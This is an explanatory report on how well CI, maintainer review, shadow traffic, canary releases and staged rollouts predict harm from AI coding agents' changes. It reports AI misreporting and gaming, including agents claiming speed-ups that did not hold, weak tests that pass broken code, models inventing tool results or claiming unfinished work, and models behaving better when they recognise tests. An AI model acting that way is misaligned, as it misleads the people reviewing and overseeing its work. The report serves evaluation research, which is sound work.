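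A failed check makes a merge only modestly less likely. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues analysed 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that each additional failed check went with about 15% lower odds of merging. For a pull request with the average 71% chance of merging, that would lower the chance to about 68%. Of 562 rejected pull requests that they could classify by hand, 99 had failed CI or tests because of the agent's own changes, while 228 had received no meaningful human attention. Similarly, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that only 35.7% of 353 rejections showed a technical failure and 33.1% had no visible reason.

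A developer can't treat every rejected pull request as bad code. Merge decisions also can't show that CI works, because maintainers usually see the CI result before they decide.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated how maintainers would judge patches that had passed hidden tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from 12 software projects. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the issues. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's automated grader, which runs the hidden tests.

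The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, and gave their main reason. Because such decisions vary between reviewers, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68% of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as they reject good patches from people.

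After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate on average (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Both gaps count patches that failed the grader as rejected, which seems fair because maintainers would have accepted such a patch for only one of the 27 issues METR checked.

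Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem, and some solved it but broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the grader now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

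METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt at a task and couldn't respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers revise their work. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. Because the maintainers were reviewing old versions of the projects, they had no live CI, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% baseline and make the agents look worse. The study covers a single benchmark and one way of running the agents, and newer models may do better. The gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but that trend was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1 when METR included only models that were the best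 available when released.

A maintainer's decision is also an early judgment. Nobody released these patches to users, so the study can't show whether the accepted ones would have caused fewer incidents than the rejected ones. A reviewer might reject a clumsy fix to a tax calculation that would have charged the right amount for years, and accept a tidy one that breaks the quarterly return. The patches that failed to solve the problem or broke other code are the most worrying for safety, because they passed the tests with faults that could reach users.

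### Running merged fixes again

An agent's claim to have made code faster is unusual because anyone can check it without waiting 90 days. Qi and colleagues took 30 merged performance fixes, built each project from before and after the change, and timed the same operation 12 times per version at each of three workload sizes. A fix met their criterion if, on the largest workload, it made the operation at least 5% faster by a statistically clear margin and reached whatever speedup the agent had claimed.

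Eighteen of the 30 changes achieved the claimed gain. Three were faster but fell short of it, six showed no gain of at least 5%, and three were slower. The result can depend on the workload. One change to a Java library made lookups 9% slower with the four keys in its own test but 4.8 times faster with 600 keys.

The tests that came with the fixes were little help in distinguishing these cases. For 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, the tests passed on that code too. Correctness tests should pass on both versions, since a speed-up isn't supposed to change the answers, but this means that passing them is no evidence of a speed-up. Even a speed test can be useless. For the build tool rsbuild, Copilot added a test requiring a function to handle 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 41 microseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower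 and still pass.

More seriously, in 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way the pull request hadn't mentioned. Qi and colleagues found this by generating new tests for the changed lines and running them on the code before and after each fix. In ten of the 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to a permission system let some queries match operations they shouldn't have. Another let blocked clients through a rate limiter once more than 1,024 clients were active. The faster lookup in the Java library missed keys that users had added in descending order, a fault the project later repaired. None of the pull requests' own tests contained the inputs that exposed these differences.

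Measuring coverage, the share of changed lines that the tests run, would not have solved the problem. The tests ran every performance-relevant line in ten fixes, and eight of those ten missed the criterion, compared with four of the other 20. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the size of the fixes, because the fully covered ones were mostly tweaks of one to five lines with little to gain.

Qi and colleagues chose these 30 fixes from those that had changed a test and could run without a network or database. The sample isn't random, so 18 in 30 is not an estimate for agents' performance work in general. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes, and only six reproduced the claimed gain. Because they used different workloads and a different criterion for those runs, comparing the two results can't show whether maintainers picked the better fixes.

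### Successive changes in SWE-CI

A clumsy fix and a well-designed one can pass the same tests, and the difference may appear only when someone has to build on the code. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to expose this difference by making agents build on their own earlier code. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of a project and targets a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

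Two agents, normally running on the same model, share the work. The architect studies the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements, and the programmer edits the code to meet them. The programmer may read the tests but not run or change them. A separate system runs the tests after each round, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. A bad design decision in the third round can therefore make the tenth harder.

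The score for each round depends on how many tests the code passes. If the starting version passes *n*₀ tests, the target passes *G*, and the agents' code passes *nᵢ* after round *i*, the score for that round is

$$a_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n_i - n_0}{G - n_0} & \text{when } n_i \ge n_0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{n_i}{n_0} - 1 & \text{when } n_i < n_0. \end{cases}$$

A score of 1 means that the code has caught up with the target, and −1 means that it fails every test that passed at the start. EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average,

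$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N},$$

in which a *γ* above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose the starting version passes 100 tests, the target passes 150, and two agents work for two rounds:

| | Tests passed after round 1 | Tests passed after round 2 | EvoScore with *γ* = 1 | EvoScore with *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
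| Fast start, then breakage | 130 | 90 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Slow start, then progress | 105 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same provider, but most models completed fewer than half of the tasks. Most also caused a regression, breaking a test that had been passing, in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. The measure is strict, because a model that broke something in 6.7% of rounds would get through 20 rounds without a regression only a quarter of the time. The programmer also couldn't run the tests before handing in its code, so ordinary CI would have caught many of these regressions before a merge.

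The static checks were misleading here too. On solved tasks, code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, which checks style and common errors. Code from all 20 scored worse than the human code on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent as the rounds went on. This could be because the agents' own poor designs made later changes harder or, as Chen and colleagues suggest, because models finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. EvoScore also ranks the models in much the same order as the share of tasks they complete, so it may mostly measure general coding ability. Testing how well the same second agent can extend each agent's finished code would better separate design quality from general coding ability.

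SWE-CI compresses months of development into a few rounds, which makes it fast enough to use during training. But the later consequences it measures are still test results, so an agent could get a perfect EvoScore with code that corrupts customers' records in a way the project's tests don't check.

### The missing link to incidents and reverts

No published study appears to have followed individual agent changes from their CI results to later incidents or reverts. Ehsani and colleagues compared CI results with merge decisions, and Kraishan compared revert rates between agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) considered but rejected reverts as a main outcome.

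The closest evidence compares AI-generated changes as a group with human-written ones. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-generated code failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human code, but that developers reverted it only about 0.9 times as often. Reviewers also raised 1.92 times as many objections to AI-generated code that had to be resolved before submission. The study suggests that the checks and reviewers may have stopped the bad changes. It is still unknown whether the AI-generated changes that failed a build at first were more likely to cause trouble later.

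Comparing CI results with revert counts for merged pull requests in a public dataset would give a distorted picture of how well CI predicts harm, because maintainers choose which failing changes to merge. Suppose 100 changes fail CI, 60 because of real faults and 40 because of flaky tests. Maintainers can usually tell the difference, and they merge 38 of the sound changes and two of the faulty ones, so 5% of the merged changes that failed CI are harmful. If 5% of the merged changes that passed CI are also harmful, CI results will seem unrelated to harm, even though most of the failures came from real faults. To avoid this mistake, a developer would have to keep the failed runs of changes that never shipped and have someone find out what caused each failure.

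## Shadow traffic and what it cannot observe

Shadow traffic can trigger faults that no test in the CI suite covers, because it uses copies of real customer requests. If the tax fix fails on one order in 2,000, copies of 30,000 orders would produce about 15 wrong totals before any customer paid one. Whether the team notices them depends on what it compares the new answers with. For an agent that acts over many steps, the comparison can become invalid after the first step.

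### Copying requests and comparing answers

While the shop tests the tax fix, a proxy (a program that passes requests to the right server) still sends each order to the old code and returns the old code's answer to the customer. In live mirroring, the proxy also sends a copy to the new code straight away. *Mirroring*, a documentation page for Istio, a tool that routes traffic between services, explains that engineers can choose what share of requests to copy and that Istio discards the new version's responses. A team that wants to compare answers has to record them itself. In replay, the team stores requests and sends them to the new code later, so it can run months of orders at once.

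*Tap compare testing for service migration*, an engineer's guide to replacing an old service, describes a proxy that bundles each request with the old service's response and sends both to the new service. The new service works on a separate copy of the database, so nothing it writes can reach customers. Engineers replace the parts that send emails or charge cards with stand-ins that do nothing or only record the call. A program then compares the two services' responses, ignores harmless differences, such as timestamps a few milliseconds apart, and logs the rest.

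Netflix used replay when it moved its mobile apps to a new programming interface. *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely* (Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel) describes a tool that sampled production requests, ran the same query on the old and new services and listed the differences. The tool found missing IDs and badly encoded accents, and it tested rules with too many inputs to check manually.

Netflix wanted the new service to give the same answers as the old one, but the tax fix is supposed to change some answers. Suppose 600 of the 30,000 copied orders include a change of address, and the 15 wrong totals belong to customers who changed it twice. The old code overcharged all 600, so all 600 totals differ, and the comparison can't separate the 585 correct new totals from the 15 wrong ones. The team would need another source of correct totals, such as an independent recalculation of the tax. A difference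 in any of the other 29,400 orders is still a warning, because the fix shouldn't change them.

Requests that change data are harder to compare. If two customers try to buy the last blender and their copied requests reach the new code in the opposite order, the old and new code will sell it to different people even if both work correctly. The starting state matters too. OpenSearch's *Replay captured traffic* tells engineers to finish copying the old data before starting a replay, because starting early can mix up the order of changes. Shin and colleagues replayed only idempotent requests, which give the same result when repeated. In *Stress Free Change Validation at Netflix*, Fernandez-Ivern reports filtering the noise down to effectively zero, but offers control over only some side effects.

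Even when a new system's responses match the old one's, shadow traffic doesn't show what happens after them. Shin and colleagues couldn't learn from replay whether viewers still pressed play as often. Amados (2026) explains in *The Data Canary* that another Netflix team rejected shadow traffic for checking its catalogue data, because replaying requests to the catalogue service doesn't reproduce playback, which involves many other services. The team used a small share of live traffic instead. In the shop, copied orders would run the tax function but not the program that prepares the quarterly return.

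### Testing the agent instead of its code

The copied orders test a tax fix that the agent has already written. They provide evidence about whether that fix is safe to ship, but very little about the agent's next change. A developer who wants to test a new version of the agent before releasing it has to copy tasks instead, such as old bug reports together with the repositories as they stood at the time. Replaying these tasks can show how often the new version goes wrong, provided someone can judge the results.

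The method also works well for models that give one answer per request. For example, a predicted arrival time doesn't alter the next request in the recording. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that by late 2025 more than 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning included shadow testing. The candidate model receives the same live inputs as the current one, and the platform logs both outputs. Teams can write their own checks or use an automatic mode, which mainly looks for a shift in the predictions. Such a shift doesn't establish that the new model is worse.

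Uber doesn't report how often a shadow result predicted a later incident. Teams can also get full credit on its safety score by running their own experiments on business results instead of shadow tests, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model ran in shadow. The company was still extending its safety practices to agents, which make decisions over several steps and call outside services.

Suppose the shop also has a support agent that can look up orders, send replacements and pay refunds. Last month, a customer wrote that a €60 blender had arrived broken and asked for a refund. The old version of the agent handled the case, and the developer now replays it with a new version.

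| Old version's recorded run | New version's shadow run | What the recording can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order and finds the blender | Books a replacement blender | No confirmation and no stock level, because nobody booked a replacement |
| Asks for a photo, and the customer sends one | Tells the customer that a new blender is on its way | A photo, which doesn't answer the message |
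| Refunds €60, and the payment succeeds | Might refund €60 as well | A successful payment on an order that had no replacement |

From the first tool call on, the recording no longer matches the new version's conversation. The real customer might have accepted the new blender or insisted on the refund. If the customer had insisted, the new version might have paid €60 without cancelling the replacement, and the shop would have lost both the money and the blender. The recording cannot show whether this would have happened, because it depends on a message the customer never wrote.

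Longer runs are more likely to leave the recorded path. If the new version makes the same call as the old one 98% of the time at each step, 36% of runs will still match after 50 calls and fewer than 2% after 200. A tolerant comparison can ignore differences that don't matter, such as reading the refund policy before the order instead of after it. But a developer who discards every run that diverges will keep the runs in which the new version behaves most like the old one, and those are the least informative about what has changed.

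One remedy is to restart at each recorded step. The developer gives the new version the old run's history up to that step and looks only at its next move, so every move responds to something that really happened. But the old version's choices created all of these situations. The new version never faces the order that it muddled by booking a replacement first, so each move can look sensible even if complete runs would go wrong.

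### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

OpenAI has tested this approach on ChatGPT and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, they used the same grader to measure these behaviours in about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases.

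OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical (median) error as a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Four of the behaviours are close to what a developer would want to know about a coding agent's reports:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
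|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting something as true after reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. The last was 21 times too low and predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the replay environment. They ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the setup. They suspect the main cause was that the replay generated responses differently from ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

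The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12. Forecasts based on a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past were right for seven. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, the simulation scored no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

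The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result. OpenAI registered a first set before release, but it didn't beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The figures in the table come from an improved simulation that the researchers ran after release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests than it is with artificial ones. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost all of the traditional evaluations.

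The method can still miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In a companion test on 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI calculated that a failure with a true rate of about three in 100,000 would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. By the same arithmetic, a shop whose support agent makes a serious refund error once in 50,000 cases would need 150,000 recorded cases for the same chance of seeing it. At 500 cases a day, recording them would take 300 days.

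The "observed" rates in this study are also a fast signal. The graders looked for bad responses but didn't track what those responses led to. Because the same graders scored the forecast and the real conversations, a kind of misbehaviour they overlooked would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### Blocked, previewed and simulated writes

A chat response can do harm only through the person who reads it, but the refund agent can pay out money. The developer can't let an untested version pay real refunds, because the test would then cause the harm it was meant to predict. The simplest safeguard is to replace the payment service with a stand-in that records each refund and reports success. But the stand-in always responds immediately, so the test can't reveal faults that appear only when the real service is slow. For example, the new version might treat a time-out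 as a failure and try again, paying the refund twice.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for giving automated workflows more autonomy, distinguishes two ways of handling writes. In "staged" mode, the workflow proposes changes for people to review. In shadow evaluation, it makes the changes, but to a safe target outside production. GitHub recommends staged mode when the main risk is poor judgment, and shadow evaluation when a team needs to test permissions, simultaneous runs or protection against duplicates.

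Suppose the customer with the broken blender writes twice, and two copies of the support agent pick up the messages. In staged mode, a reviewer may see two sensible proposals to refund €60 and approve both. If the agents used a test payment account instead, the developer would see €120 leave the account. Neither method supplies the customer's next message. The test account also reveals faults caused by slow payments only if its own payments are sometimes slow.

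GitHub places shadow evaluation between staged mode and direct changes to production. It also advises saving the workflow's prediction at the time of the decision, because a prediction reconstructed later from logs is unreliable evidence. The release process in AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* has no shadow stage and goes from behavioural tests and a security scan to a gradual release in production.

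The other option is to have a language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent, some of which involved hundreds of tool calls. The simulating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A second model then tried to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference.

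A simulated tool response can be realistic and still wrong. If the new refund agent tries to pay the same customer twice, "payment accepted" and "duplicate rejected" are both plausible, and the number of double refunds in the test depends on which one the simulator returns. Read-only access doesn't reliably show which response is correct, because a query made a month later may show an order that the old version of the agent has already refunded.

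When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4's coding work with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in its real runs. This is a favourable case, because a model repeating its own work is more likely to make tool calls whose real responses were recorded. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run helps less when a new model takes a substantially different path. The simulation predicted more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 in most categories, but OpenAI's two accounts give no observed rates from GPT-5.5's later use as a coding agent.

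## Canary releases and staged rollouts

In a canary release, real customers reply to the new version of the support agent and real payments go through, so the developer doesn't need to simulate either. If the agent both replaces and refunds a broken blender, the shop loses money only in the few conversations the new version handles. Likewise, if the tax fix miscalculates, only the few customers in its canary are charged the wrong amount. The developer accepts this limited harm to learn how a change behaves in production. A canary can reveal a harm only if the harm appears during the canary and affects something the team measures.

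### From a few servers to full release

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a tool that Google uses to check hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. A release program first installs the change on a small group of servers, the canary. It then sends the tool a list of those servers, a list of servers on the old version as the control, and the period to compare. The tool collects the same measurements from both groups, such as the crash rate and the share of requests that fail, and runs a statistical test on each. It needs at least five minutes of data. If every test passes, the tool returns PASS and the release can continue. Otherwise it returns FAIL, and the release program can undo the change or alert an engineer.

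The comparison is fair only if the two groups differ in little except the version they run. Servers that have been up for weeks have had time to store frequently used data in memory, so a new canary may look slow beside them. According to Dauginis and Chen in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, avoids this problem by starting new servers on both the old and new versions for each release and comparing the two groups on live traffic. Google warns against the simpler alternative of replacing every server and comparing the service before and after, because a Monday release would be compared with the old version under weekend traffic.

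For the support agent, the developer should randomly assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, so that the same version handles all of a customer's requests. If the canary answers a customer's first message and the control answers the second, a bad first answer can make the control look worse.

### What a PASS means

Davidovič and Beyer say the tool is meant to answer "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" and doesn't try to establish absolute health. The agent makes an absolute claim when it says a change is safe to ship, namely that the change will cause no wrong tax charge and no long outage in 90 days. The old tax code overcharges every customer who changes the delivery address. A fix that still overcharged half of them would pass because it would be clearly better than the control, even though it would produce wrong tax charges every day.

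Small losses can also add up across releases, because each new version becomes the next control. One test that Davidovič and Beyer mention allows a measurement to rise by up to 5%. Twenty releases in a row could each raise the error rate by 4% and pass, which would more than double the rate. Google's guide to canaries recommends checking fixed targets for the whole service as well.

The tool also learns what is normal for each program, so it ignores a test that usually fails when that program changes. This prevents many false alarms, but Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, the tool will eventually classify its behavior as normal. An automated agent that resubmits a change after every FAIL could cause this much faster than a person would.

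A PASS may also mean only that the canary was too small. If the canary and the control each serve 1,000 requests and fail once, no sensible test will show that the canary is worse, but its true failure rate could still be several times the control's. The tool reports no confidence score, so that release programs don't have to interpret one. A developer who wants to use canary verdicts as training labels should keep the number of requests and failures behind each one, because a PASS after 500 requests is much weaker evidence than a PASS after 50,000.

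Davidovič and Beyer estimate that Google's canary tool has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and report that groups without it have noticeably more of them. Those groups may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they test. Google's team considered letting some failed canaries through at random to measure the tool's effect, but expected the result to be too noisy.

### Size, duration and choice of measurements

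Severe faults are easy to detect if the team measures each version separately. In an example from Google's guide, a canary release receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of those requests. The error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which might be mistaken for ordinary noise, but the canary's 20% rate is clearly abnormal.

Subtler faults take far more traffic. If the control fails at rate *p*₀ and the canary at rate *p*₁, the usual approximation for the number of requests needed in each group is

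$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, *n* is about 23,500. The table shows how long this and other rises take to detect on a service with a million requests a day, if the control is the same size as the canary.

| Canary's failure rate (control: 0.1%) | Requests needed in each group | Time with a 1% canary | Time with a 10% canary |
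|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 2.4 days | 5.6 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 165 days | 16.5 days |

Many canaries last an hour and could miss a doubling of the failure rate. A 1% canary would need longer than the agent's whole 90-day window to detect a one-tenth rise in that rate. Using all the remaining traffic as the control would reduce the number of canary requests needed from 23,500 to about 15,700, or about 1.6 days' worth. But most of those control servers would have been running for a long time, which makes the comparison less fair.

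A smaller canary reduces the harm from severe faults but not from small rises in the failure rate. Detecting the rise to 0.2% takes 23,500 canary requests whatever the canary's size, so about 24 extra requests fail either way, and a 1% canary takes ten times as long as a 10% canary to detect it. Detecting a severe fault takes a minimum time, and a larger canary serves more requests in that time. If a release fails 20% of requests and the team needs five minutes to notice, about 7 requests fail on a 1% canary, 69 on a 10% canary and 694 with no canary at all. Google therefore recommends starting with a small canary that checks for crashes and failed requests, then using a larger one for measurements that need more data.

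Adding measurements lets a canary detect more kinds of harm but also makes false alarms more likely. Google's guide suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen. With twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 46% of harmless changes would fail at least one. Making each test strict enough to bring that down to 5% would raise the number of requests needed from 23,500 to about 41,000, which a 1% canary would take four days to collect. Even with a single measurement, a team that tests the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level will raise a false alarm on about 19% of harmless changes.

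CloudKitchens at first rolled back a release whenever any test failed, and unreliable measurements caused many needless rollbacks. Now only tests with a good record trigger automatic rollback, while newer tests alert an engineer or just record the result. Dauginis and Chen report that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. The company estimates its false alarm rate by labelling some releases by hand and the rest with a language model, but Dauginis and Chen don't publish it, so an unknown number of the 1,100 may have been harmless.

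The pace of releases limits how long each canary can run. Google advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A team that releases 20 times a day can then run each canary for at most 72 minutes, which is enough for 500 requests on a 1% canary of the same service. If coding agents produce more changes, the team has to run shorter canaries, use larger ones or put several changes into each release. A FAIL on a combined release doesn't show which change was at fault, so it is a poor label for any one of them.

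### What zero failures can establish

The team may see no failures at all. If each request fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the data can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a shop with 10,000 orders a day, a fault at that rate would produce about 2,700 wrong charges in 90 days. A canary of 1,000 orders would miss the fault imagined earlier, which affects one order in 2,000, about 61% of the time.

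The agent claimed a 97% chance of no wrong charges. With 900,000 orders in 90 days, the chance of a wrong charge on any one order would have to be below about one in 30 million. To show this from a clean canary alone, the shop would have to watch nearly 90 million orders, which would take 24 years even if every order went to the new code. The agent's claim therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as how often similar changes caused harm in the past. The canary can lower the estimate sharply if it finds a fault, but a clean result raises it only a little.

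Requests are seldom independent, which weakens the evidence further. If the 1,000 requests came from 20 customers, and the fault depends on a customer's settings, the canary provides only 20 independent observations. Zero failures would then be consistent with a fault that affects up to 14% of customers.

### What stages add

A staged rollout continues the comparison for longer, at a larger scale and with more kinds of users. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the order in which Microsoft rolls out changes to Azure, its cloud service. A change passes through environments called stage, canary and pilot, then goes to a lightly used region, busier regions, half of the paired regions and finally the other half.

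A staged rollout needs enough time at each stage to catch faults that develop slowly. One Azure network update crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after installation, because its installation script had skipped one hardware revision and left old firmware running with a new driver. The stages also need to cover varied settings and machines, since some faults may appear only with a particular one. Another Azure update worked until it reached a region in the south of France, where it exposed a bug in a different component. Engineers stopped it after it had affected three customer subscriptions.

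Some faults appear only when enough servers run the new version. Suppose the shop runs 100 servers that each open one connection to a database with a limit of 150, and a new version opens two. When 10% of the servers run the new version, all 100 together use 110 connections. Everything still works at 50%, but the next server to be upgraded exceeds the limit. Because both versions share the database, requests from either may then fail, and a comparison between them could show no difference.

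The percentage on a rollout dashboard says little about how thoroughly users have exercised the change. A better measure is the number of times the fault would have appeared:

$$\text{expected failures} = \sum_j s_j \, r \, t_j \, f_j,$$

where *sⱼ* is the share of traffic in stage *j*, *r* is the total number of orders a day, *tⱼ* is the length of the stage in days and *fⱼ* is the share of that stage's orders that trigger the fault. For the tax fix, with a fault in one order in 2,000 and an address change in one order in 50, a three-day rollout might look like this:

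| Share of orders | Length | Orders handled | Orders with a changed address | Expected wrong totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 100 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1 day | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 day | 5,000 | 100 | 2.5 |

The first stage has a 5% chance of producing a wrong total, and all three together have about a 95% chance. If the first stage consisted of the shop's own staff, who collect their orders at work and never change the address, *f* would be zero however many orders they placed. These percentages are only the chances that a wrong total occurs. A canary that measures errors and delays won't detect it, because the overcharged customer's order goes through normally.

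### Microsoft's Gandalf

Azure uses a system called Gandalf to decide whether rollouts may continue. Azure starts more than 300 rollouts a day, and many overlap on the same machines, so Gandalf has to identify which one, if any, caused a fault. Its fast layer examines the hour before and after each installation and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower layer looks for latent faults by applying more complex analysis to 30 days of data, which takes about three hours. Li and colleagues report that most catastrophic faults appear within the first hour, so the fast layer can stop the worst releases early.

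The system first forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, based on the previous 30 days, and flags counts more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then gives every recent update a score for each flagged type:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \log\frac{P_i - B + 1}{B + 1}.$$

*Pᵢ* is the number of faults within one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours or the whole period so far after the update. The weights *wᵢ* for these windows are 8, 4, 2 and 1, respectively. *B* is the number of faults in the 72 hours before the update, and a window counts only if *Pᵢ* is larger than *B*. Subtracting *B* rules out updates that arrived after the faults had started, such as an operating-system update that coincided with faults in old firmware.

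The weights also make late faults harder to trace. If an update causes 40 faults in the first hour, they fall in all four windows, whose weights add up to 15. If the same 40 faults appear on the third day, they fall in only the last two windows, whose weights add up to 3, so the score is a fifth as high. Another update with a few faults soon after installation could then get the blame.

Gandalf next rules out an update as the cause if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received it. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases determines whether the damage is widespread enough to stop the rollout. By design, a fault that harms only a few customers may not stop a release.

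Li and colleagues report separate results for two kinds of software. For the data plane, the software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over what they describe as eight months between January and November 2018. Precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false, and recall was 100%. Gandalf had been in service for more than 18 months by then or soon after, but these figures cover only those eight months.

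Recall normally means the share of bad releases that a system catches, but Gandalf's 100% means that no bad rollout caused an outage in Microsoft's three most serious classes. That figure excludes smaller harms, damage that didn't register as an outage and anything that engineers failed to trace to a rollout. Gandalf is also the last of four safeguards, so testing, the staged process itself and simpler monitors also helped prevent serious outages. Even if all 155 failures would have become serious outages, a system that misses about 2% in the long run could still have caught every one.

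Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall on the control plane, the services that create and manage customers' machines. Across more than 1,200 regional releases, it raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of 94.9% by the usual definition. The published 99.8% matches the share of approved releases that were sound, which would be high for almost any system when most releases are harmless.

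One of Gandalf's errors shows why delayed harm is hard to trace to its cause. An update accidentally deleted an important folder, but nothing failed at first. Later, a customer updated the operating system on a virtual machine, which needed the folder, and the machine developed faults. Gandalf attributed the faults to the operating-system update. If a developer used such results as labels, the update that deleted the folder would be labeled safe and the operating-system update harmful.

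The system also depends on engineers to decide which faults matter. They had customised the importance of 47% of fault types. When Li and colleagues removed the customised settings for new types in a test on control-plane releases, recall fell by 73.2%. If a coding agent introduces an unfamiliar kind of fault, the system could miss it until an engineer adjusts the settings.

### Outages that staging didn't prevent

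On 12 June 2025, a change that Google had rolled out region by region two weeks earlier brought down much of its cloud. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an affected customer's status page, reproduces Google's report. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to the cloud is authorised and within its quota.

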